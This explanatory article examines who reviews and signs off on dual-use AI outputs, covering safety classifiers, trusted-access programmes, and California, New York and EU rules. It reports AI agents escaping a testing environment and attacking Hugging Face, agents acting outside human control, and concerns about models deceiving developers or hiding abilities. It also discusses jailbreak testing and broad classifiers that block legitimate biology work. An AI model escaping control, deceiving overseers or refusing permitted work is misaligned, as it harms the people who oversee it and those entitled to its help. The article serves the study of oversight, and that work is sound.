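# Dual-use review of AI model outputs: who signs off, and whether it works

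## What is dual-use review of AI outputs, and where does it happen?

Dual-use review means checking work that could serve both a legitimate purpose and a seriously harmful one, and deciding whether it may go ahead. In artificial intelligence, that work is a model's output, such as an answer about a virus, a protein design, a piece of code, or a description of an unfixed security flaw. The checks range from software that scans an answer as the model writes it to expert panels that may take three months to review one research proposal.

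In May 2026 someone asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism genetically to give it a new or stronger property. The proposed research concerned the transmissibility and immune evasion of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause fever and severe pain for weeks or months. An automated safety filter blocked the request, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

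No one could tell from the text of the application whether that was the right call. Chikungunya has no licensed treatment, and this kind of research could lead to better vaccines and drugs, but it could also make the virus more dangerous. Because chikungunya already circulates in nature, a deliberate release would look much like an ordinary outbreak. Anthropic's staff were worried partly because the application suggested that the researchers were civilians, yet a military institute was to host the work. They traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers and disguised traffic from countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Even then, the company did not claim that the scientists meant harm. The New York Times, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, reported that it withheld their names partly because it was unsure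 of their aims.

Wording can also change while the research stays the same. After the investigation, Claude again received material from the chikungunya project, which now described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function, and helped to edit it. In a separate case, Claude took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. That project concerned the genes these viruses use to disable a host's defences. Its stated aim was to weaken the virus, and the filter let it through, although Anthropic concedes that the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen those genes. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, argue that the risk depends on who the user is, what they intend, how skilled they are and what laboratory tools and materials they can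 reach. Little of this is reliably clear from a request for help.

An *output* is anything an AI model produces, and it is *dual-use* if it is useful both for legitimate work and for causing serious harm. A *review gate* is a point that an output or a model cannot pass until someone or something has checked it. A *sign-off* is a recorded approval by a named person or body that accepts responsibility for letting something through.

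### What a sign-off is not

Automated blocking is one of several processes that look like a sign-off but do a different job. The filter that stopped the chikungunya request was a classifier, a system that reads a request or an answer and scores it for danger. People choose what it looks for and how high a score triggers a block, but nobody is responsible for the decision in each case. When a classifier lets something pass, the record shows only that it didn't trigger a block. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins and to build a collection of venom molecules, largely without interference. The company had deliberately designed its classifier to keep novices from known weapons capable of catastrophe, and novel toxins fell mostly outside that scope. Although somebody was responsible for choosing the scope, nobody approved the toxin work itself.

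Advice is also different from sign-off, because someone else may overrule it. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a powerful model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The sign-off therefore belongs to the executives, even though the advisers may know far more about the danger.

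A user's own declaration of purpose is weaker than either, because it comes from the party that wants the answer. The declaration gives a reviewer something to check and can make a lie easier to punish later. But one user posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector while drafting documents for an anti-torpedo weapon with Claude's help. Anthropic concluded that the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer.

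All of these roles except the automated block appear side by side in one procedure, which the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lays down for federally funded biology:

- The lead scientist attests in writing whether the project meets the policy's definition of dangerous, or potentially dangerous, gain-of-function research. This is a declaration.
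- A designated contact at the research institution certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate and truthful.
- If the project is potentially dangerous, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest weighs its risks and benefits together with the scientist.
- An independent body then reviews the case and makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable. This is advice.
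- The funding agency decides whether to pay for the work. This is the sign-off.

The institutional contact's certification is the easiest to misread, because it can look like a judgment that the experiment is a good idea. The signature has legal consequences, but the contact is certifying only that the paperwork is true. The procedure is also very new, and agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue the guidance that puts it into practice.

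### The four places of review

AI outputs can meet a review gate at four places, and the reviewers see something different at each.

| Place | What reviewers examine | Who reviews | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer in live use | The request and the model's reply | Mostly software; staff investigate suspicious accounts | Usually before the reply reaches the user; investigations often come afterwards |
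| A design or finding | A DNA sequence, a molecule, a security flaw | DNA makers, laboratories, whoever controls disclosure | After the output leaves the AI system, before anyone builds or discloses it |
| A whole model | Its dangerous abilities and the safeguards around it | The developer's advisers and leadership, sometimes outsiders | Before release, so before the public receives any output |
| A research project or paper | The plan, the work in progress, the manuscript | Institutional committees, funders, journal editors | Before funding, during the work and before publication; an AI output behind the project has normally left the system already |

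In live use, the reviewer is almost always a program. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes layers of automated review: the model's trained refusals, a fast classifier that picks out sensitive topics, and a second model that judges the reply and can block it. People write the policy and decide who qualifies for trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users some answers that the public cannot get. The nearest thing to a sign-off in live use is therefore the decision to approve a user, rather than a particular answer.

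Staff also review users' past activity, because a filter that judges one message at a time can miss a harmful task that a user breaks into harmless-looking steps or spreads over several accounts. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warns of this weakness in *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) and therefore lists monitoring of behaviour over time as a separate safeguard. This review happens after the model has answered, so investigators can close an account but cannot take back what the user has already received.

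Designs and findings are reviewed before someone turns them into something physical. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers changed a drug-discovery program to select for toxicity instead of against it. Within hours it listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. Such a list is already sensitive, but nobody can be poisoned until someone makes one of the molecules. For genetic designs, the corresponding step is DNA synthesis, when a company makes physical DNA from a sequence. Companies that screen their orders compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and check the customer's identity, institution and stated purpose. As of July 2025, no law required companies to screen orders and some did not, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

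Unlike any check an AI company can run, synthesis screening works regardless of which model produced the design. This matters a great deal in biology because anyone can run an open-source tool on their own computer, where no company can read the output. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading biological AI tools, in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Review could also happen in automated laboratories. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) proposes requiring explicit human authorization for any physical experiment that an AI system initiates, and a log of who gave it. For a security flaw, the equivalent decision is whether to disclose it, to whom and when.

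A single approval of a whole model covers millions of later answers. Reviewers cannot read those answers in advance, so they have to judge from tests of what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says that its advisory group reads reports on both capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for written Risk Reports and external review.

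Reviewers have the most context when they review a research project, because they know who will do the work, where and with what precautions, and they can review it again later. Under the 2026 policy, the institution's committee re-examines an approved high-risk project at least once a year. A scientist whose work turns out to meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The policy covers AI only in part, applying when a proposal includes plans to create a dangerous agent that came out of computational work. Purely computational design remains permitted unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government lists as a concern. For publication, the U.S. government only suggests that journal editors "could consider" stricter review than ordinary peer review.

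Dual-use review began with research projects. A 2012 US policy covered life-science research that the federal government funded or conducted, and a 2014 policy set out what research institutions with federal money had to do, according to the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the US health department. Both policies use the term *dual-use research of concern*, meaning research whose results someone could readily misapply to cause serious harm. AI developers later adopted the vocabulary. OpenAI, for example, lists "dual-use research on dangerous agents" among the things it trains its models not to assist. Committee review was harder to apply to AI outputs. One researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, too many for a committee to deliberate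 on each one.

### What would count as success

A review works if it stops dangerous outputs, lets useful ones through and makes its decision traceable to a person. The first two aims conflict, and three measures describe how a check balances them. *Recall* is the share of dangerous items that the check flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are dangerous.

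Suppose a model receives 10,000 harmless requests and 10 dangerous ones, and a classifier flags 100 of the harmless requests and 9 of the dangerous ones. Only 9 of its 109 flags are real, so its precision is about 8%, even though its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 1%. A human reviewer will find that about eleven out of twelve flags are false alarms. Precision is this low because dangerous requests are rare, so a high score on a test set full of them is a poor guide to precision in real use.

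OpenAI's tests of biology requests show the tension between blocking dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998 for responding safely to severe requests, up from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for not refusing harmless requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978. The trade looks favourable on paper, though a vaccine researcher whose harmless request is refused might disagree. These figures cover only the model's own behaviour, without the filters around it.

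A review can also stop every exchange it is meant to stop and still have little effect on laboratory work. In the chikungunya case, the evidence indicated that Anthropic's classifier had blocked every exchange about the original request, a perfect result by the measures above. But the platform's operator returned within days of the ban and later routed biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, and the research advanced.

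Traceability is the aim that a classifier cannot meet alone. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking research results that AI produces, recommends that researchers record who decided what, because a software check certifies only what the software examined. The same reasoning applies to dangerous outputs. But recording who made a decision does not guarantee that it was a good one. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone, with losses most common in decision-making tasks. He warns against keeping a human "ceremonially" in the loop. A sign-off is worth little unless the person giving it is competent to judge the case, has seen the relevant evidence and is free to refuse.

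## Does any law require someone to sign off?

No known AI law in California, New York or the European Union requires a named person to sign off on individual dual-use outputs before users receive them. This is certain for California, because the full text of the state's main AI safety law contains no such duty. For New York and the EU, the conclusion relies on summaries by lawyers and policy researchers, and the duties they describe fall on companies. Older laws can still apply to individual outputs. Export controls, for example, can require a licence before someone sends certain technical information abroad, whether a person or a model wrote it.

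The EU's AI Act contains one rule about individual outputs, which requires two people to confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. That rule addresses mistaken identity rather than weapons. For dual-use work, the three sets of rules apply to whole companies and models, not to individual outputs.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
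|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses misuse risk | Large developers | Large developers | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| Who must approve or attest | No named person; the company must follow its own published framework | No named person known; the company must follow its own published framework | No named person known; the provider judges whether the risk is acceptable |
| What they file or publish | Framework, report at release, incident reports, regular summaries of risk from internal use | Disclosures, risk-management documents, incident reports | Framework and model report for the EU's AI Office, incident reports |
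| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

### California: the company writes the rule it must follow

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an unofficial copy of the full text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers developers whose models take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Its strictest requirements apply to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

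These large developers must assess "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. A model could contribute, for example, by giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Information that anyone could already find in much the same form elsewhere does not count.

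Each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and reviews all this "as part of the decision to deploy". By the time it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The law therefore requires a review before release, but it does not specify who carries it out, whether that person can stop the release, or whose name is recorded.

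A sign-off can still become a legal requirement indirectly, because a large developer must comply with the framework it has written. If the framework requires a particular executive to decide on releases, releasing a model without that executive's decision could break the law. The company can change this rule, but it must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

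A company's legal obligations also depend on which document it designates as its framework. Anthropic has two such documents, according to its transparency page. It uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, to comply with SB 53, while its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is not in itself a failure to follow the legally required framework. A misleading public statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk could still violate the law.

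Under SB 53, the state will learn little about individual dangerous outputs that review misses. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But if a filter misses a request and a model gives someone a working protocol for a dangerous virus, that normally counts as an incident only if catastrophic harm follows. The other categories cover model theft or loss of control that leads to injury or death, and models that deceive their developer in ways that materially raise catastrophic risk. The state's incident reports will therefore omit most near misses and be a poor measure of how often output review fails.

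The law gives some protection to individual reviewers who refuse to go along with a release, but no power to block it. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except when a report concerns one of them.

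Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the heaviest duties.

California came closer to requiring a signature in 2024 with SB 1047, under which a company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. Even that signature would have covered the company's safety procedures as a whole, not individual answers. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and later signed the narrower SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

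### New York: similar duties and a regulator with more power

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul considered its obligations too broad and too vague, so she signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They align the law with California's and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

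New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers must file disclosures, publish detailed risk-management documents and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. As in California, the largest developers must adopt, publish and follow a framework. The law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

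The main difference between the California and New York laws is the regulator. California's Attorney General has to take a company to court over a framework the company wrote. New York's amended law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, so the department may be able to specify in more detail what a developer must do. It is unclear whether it will ask for a named signatory.

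### The EU: a duty to assess, with wide discretion over how

The AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with "systemic risk", its category for the most capable models. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, including biological ones, and report serious incidents. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and imposing fines, as The Next Web reported in August 2026 in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

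A voluntary Code of Practice gives providers one way to meet these duties. Under its safety and security chapter, a provider draws up a framework, decides whether each model's systemic risks are acceptable, and explains that decision in a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The provider also clearly defines who within the company is responsible for systemic risk. This process is closer to a sign-off than anything in SB 53 because the provider must justify its decision to a regulator. However, the provider still makes the decision, which covers a model rather than individual outputs.

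GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from an AI governance research group, concludes that providers have considerable discretion under the Act over how they evaluate and document biological risks and what they tell the AI Office. Companies use different test methods, baselines and reporting formats. For example, two companies could both describe their model's biological risk as low, one after comparing the model with an internet search and the other after comparing it with an older model. A regulator reading both reports could not tell which model was safer.

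GovAI also finds that evaluations have focused on the public version of a model and covered trusted access programmes less consistently. This is a serious gap for output review, because an assessment of the public version may not reflect the risk of answers only vetted users can get.

Regulators also have limited information about what a provider does after it learns something worrying. GovAI singles out monitoring and escalation (passing a flagged case to a human reviewer or to someone more senior). A company can therefore document its assessment well at launch while the AI Office knows little about who will see a dangerous case six months later.

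The priorities among GovAI's nine recommendations include evaluating trusted access separately, setting up processes for escalation and incident reports after release, and specifying in advance what a company will do when a model crosses a given danger threshold. GovAI also recommends that providers test safeguards against biological misuse and report in a standard format how much a model helps with biological tasks. Some of this would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. Letting each company choose its own test method is useful while methods are changing quickly, since a fixed test could soon be out of date, but it makes it hard for the regulator to check whether the company's approval was justified.

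### The US government: a voluntary review that may work as a licence

A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, so in principle a company could decline the examination.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reaches a different conclusion about practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. Because officials have just shown that they can take a model off the market, developers have a strong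 reason to get their agreement before release.

The argument is persuasive about incentives but weaker as a description of the law. A licence normally means that a company may not sell without permission, under criteria it can read and a decision it can challenge. The Commerce Department instead relied on its separate export-control powers, and OpenAI responded to a request. Outsiders also have little evidence to settle the matter, because as of early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. They cannot tell which official, if any, approves a model or what record that official leaves. However officials use it, the framework concerns access to models and makes no one responsible for a particular answer.

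### Can anyone hold a company to its own process?

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, made a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the launch as the first that OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

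*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project argued this classification triggered a further promise in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The company had committed to safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and it appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

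The dispute then depended largely on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said that indirect tests had not shown such autonomy and that expert judgment, including its Safety Advisory Group's, confirmed the result. It also acknowledged having no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should in any case have clarified an unclear rule before the release.

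OpenAI had an approval process and says it completed it. The disagreement was over whether the people involved had applied the right rule, which a signature would not have resolved. SB 53 may be stricter here than OpenAI's reply implies, because it excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out "how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it.

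A larger test came in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho reports that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The attack happened before any release, so a review at release would have come too late. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of using models internally, but they send the state only summaries of those assessments.

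California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued. The first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Department of Justice) cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which are far older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it had strict controls while violating its own internal policies, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

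California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It is also asking for $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). That is far below SB 53's maximum, but SB 53 provides for a fine, not a court order to change how a company tests its models.

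OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and that it was engaging constructively with Bonta's office. Most of these steps came after the attack. Bonta also disputes that OpenAI cooperated, alleging that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If he is right, even a state with subpoena powers has struggled to obtain the records that would show who knew what.

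Four days earlier, advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair-competition law over incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order. Both suits are only allegations so far.

OpenAI also has a more specific obligation, under an agreement rather than a statute. When Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement with it that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a trade-news summary of a Politico report. Unlike SB 53, the agreement makes a particular body responsible for reviewing every model, but it binds only OpenAI.

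## What happens when a chatbot's answer is flagged as dangerous?

Software blocks or releases a flagged answer while the user waits, and people may examine the account afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the company's system in enough detail to follow one request through it. The card covers Sol, OpenAI's flagship model when it came out in July, and two cheaper models. The system for GPT-6 Astra has the same basic design.

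Suppose someone asks Sol why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. The question could come from a vaccine laboratory or from someone who wants to grow a virus for an attack. OpenAI lists this kind of troubleshooting among the dual-use help it withholds from the general public. The request can pass through six stages, and OpenAI's published results cover roughly the stages before people get involved.

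| Stage | What happens | OpenAI's results for biology (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own refusal | Sol declines or gives a safe answer | Safety score of 0.943 on severe requests and 0.911 on dual-use ones; 0.989 for answering harmless ones |
| Topic classifier | Fast software picks out sensitive subjects | No separate figure |
| Reasoning check | A slower model blocks or releases the answer | 94.8% recall, together with the topic classifier |
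| Automated account review | Software looks for patterns of misuse | None |
| Human review | A person examines some accounts | None |
| Action on the account | OpenAI restricts, suspends or bans the user | None |

### From the question to the block

OpenAI trains Sol to decline dangerous biology requests or to answer them without the dangerous detail. It trains the filters separately so that they and the model are less likely to fail on the same request. To measure the model alone, OpenAI used prompts from real conversations, synthetic data and red-teaming, in which testers try to get round the safeguards. Sol did slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which scored 0.958 on severe requests and 0.926 on dual-use ones. But Sol was much more willing to answer harmless questions, where GPT-5.5 scored only 0.917. OpenAI reports that Astra then raised the dual-use score to 0.970.

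OpenAI also ran a harder test, again without the filters, using a fixed set of adversarial prompts. Sol refused only 10.3% of the prompts in the severe biology category, while Astra refused 98.2%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sol, because OpenAI's attacking models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacking model that played no part in Astra's training, so familiarity with the attackers cannot fully explain Astra's result.

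If Sol starts to answer the virus question, a fast classifier scans the messages to see whether they concern biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, without judging how dangerous they are. Part of the classifier works on the model's *activations*, the internal numerical signals the model produces as it writes. In higher-risk uses, if these signals suggest that harmful text is coming, the system can also stop sending words to the user's screen until a further check blocks or clears the answer.

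Anything the topic classifier flags goes to a slower model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model decides which category in a taxonomy of threats the reply fits, if any, and blocks high-risk replies. It should stop a member of the public from getting detailed help with the virus experiment. *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a researcher's post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the message that blocked users see. The message explains that OpenAI is careful with biological research and adds, "Eligible researchers can apply for Trusted Access."

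OpenAI tested these filters on a deliberately difficult set of conversations. Some were borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from real use, some came from its technical investigations team, and some were synthetic, to cover behaviour it had not seen in practice. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples. The filters flagged 87.7% of the dangerous biology prompts and 89.7% of the dangerous answers. Overall recall was 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity.

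OpenAI does not explain how the overall figure follows from the other two. The natural reading is that the system catches a dangerous exchange if it flags either the prompt or the answer. If misses on prompts and misses on answers were independent, the system would miss only about 1.3% of dangerous exchanges (12.3% × 10.3%). It actually misses 5.2%, four times as many. On that reading, the filters are more likely to miss an answer when they have missed the prompt, so checking both gives less protection than the separate figures suggest.

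Readers also cannot tell which filter is responsible for the misses. The safety reasoner receives only what the topic classifier passes on, so if the classifier caught 96% of dangerous exchanges, even a perfect reasoner could not raise overall recall above 96%. OpenAI also gives no false positive rate with these recall figures. Real-world recall could be higher than 94.8%, because OpenAI chose hard cases, or lower, because a test set drawn partly from known cases will underrepresent kinds of misuse that nobody at the company has noticed. For the less familiar threat of novel pathogens, OpenAI had red-teamers attempt six new stand-in tasks and reports an early recall figure of 93.5% on their key prompts.

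A miss rate of one in twenty sounds alarming for biological weapons. OpenAI worries less about a single miss because it expects an attacker to need tailored help over many steps and to be worn down by frequent refusals and bans. That is plausible for a novice, but an expert stuck on one problem may need only one good answer, and OpenAI's own threat model includes experts working with known pathogens.

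### Anthropic passes the request to a weaker model

Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers it, which Anthropic calls a *fallback*. At launch the fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8, according to HLTH (2026), a health-industry outlet. By August it was Opus 5.

The reasoning for falling back to a weaker model is that Fable 5 is dangerous mainly for what it can do that weaker models can't. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere. A weaker model gives that user less help. The fallback also makes false alarms less harmful, since a nursing student whose question trips the classifier can still get an answer. But each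 time Anthropic replaces the fallback with a better model, a flagged user may get more help, unless that model's own safeguards improve too. For cybersecurity, OpenAI similarly lets blocked users of GPT-5.6 retry on a less capable model.

Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's first biology classifier block almost everything in the field. Legitimate and harmful biology often look alike. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Building a classifier that could tell legitimate work from harmful work would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months, so Anthropic released the model with a crude one and accepted many false positives. People asking about their lab results or studying biology were among those who got the weaker model.

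On 7 August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the classifier. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate restricted from permitted content, and described harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

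The safety checks are harder to assess because Anthropic gives no recall figure for the new classifier. It says it verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research. The 85% reduction in fallbacks does not measure recall. If 1,000 fallbacks had included five dangerous requests, the update would leave 150 fallbacks, and the reduction would be 85% whether those 150 contained all five dangerous requests or none. There is some reason to think the loss in recall was small. Anthropic was mostly trimming a safety margin of requests that were very probably harmless, and requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to fall back. For that reason, the company said in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

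Far less is documented about Google and xAI, which makes the Grok models. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) found that both companies, like OpenAI and Anthropic, run filters that can block a request regardless of how the model would have responded. The researchers identified the filters from error messages and other returned signals, which cannot show what happens to a request after it is blocked. There are no known public figures for the recall of either company's biology filter or for how many people review what it blocks.

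### Who looks at the account afterwards?

Most blocked requests probably never reach a person. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a block triggers automated review, and human review follows "when needed". The 2026 system cards are no more definite. Once an account reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI may escalate it for deeper automated review and, "in certain cases, manual review". Repeated attempts to get practical help that OpenAI prohibits could be enough to reach that level, though one question about a failed virus experiment might not be.

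OpenAI can then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for trusted access, remove access to advanced biology capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. In egregious cases it may tell the police. With Astra, it can also make the model more cautious for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI does not specify whether a person must approve a ban, so possibly no individual signs off on even the most serious of these decisions.

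Deciding whom to ban is difficult when many people share one account, as in the chikungunya case. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach a safety identifier to each end user's requests, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off everyone else. The identifier is optional and helps only if the business assigns it honestly.

There are no known public figures for how many people at OpenAI or Anthropic review biology cases, what hours they cover, how long they spend on each case or how often they disagree with the software. OpenAI said in 2025 that people with master's degrees and PhDs in biology had helped create and check its evaluation data, but it has not said that they also review live cases. It also said that early deployments had helped it to "work out the kinks in our human review workflows", but did not describe what had gone wrong.

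Human review is slow, so the number of flags matters. If a case took ten minutes, one person could review 48 in an eight-hour day, and 10,000 flags a day would need more than 200 reviewers. These figures are invented, but they show why a company would put another layer of software between the filter and its staff, and why "manual review" could mean anything from a biologist reading weeks of conversation to a contractor glancing at a summary.

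OpenAI has a written policy behind its filters. It gave the exact wording to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, along with other information that real attackers would not have, and the institute used this to look for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. In every round of testing, the institute found, often within hours, jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity requests. OpenAI worked to fix each reported jailbreak before launch, though the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. These results give OpenAI good reason to keep the policy's wording and its account thresholds private. It is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing whether reviewers have biology degrees or how long they typically spend on a case.

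OpenAI's system cards describe no way to appeal a block or request human review of the blocked answer. OpenAI acknowledges in the cards that acting against accounts is "a coarse tool" and that the software may flag valuable defensive work, and it points to trusted access as the remedy. Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 classifier mentions no human review of individual requests. The company does remove users who persistently try to jailbreak its models, according to TIME's 2025 article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

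### Trusted access: approving the user in advance

Under trusted access, people vet applicants before they ask their first question. OpenAI does this vetting itself, and its biology programme is for organisations. In the application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, it asks for a verifiable identity and affiliation, proof of authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. It can request more documents before approval and at any time afterwards. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health and supervised teaching.

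Whoever signs the form attests that the information is accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge after reasonable diligence, that they have the authority to sign and the necessary internal approvals, and that they will tell OpenAI immediately if anything changes. The organisation is also asked to vouch for its internal controls, including channels for reporting misconduct, precautions against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. It must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

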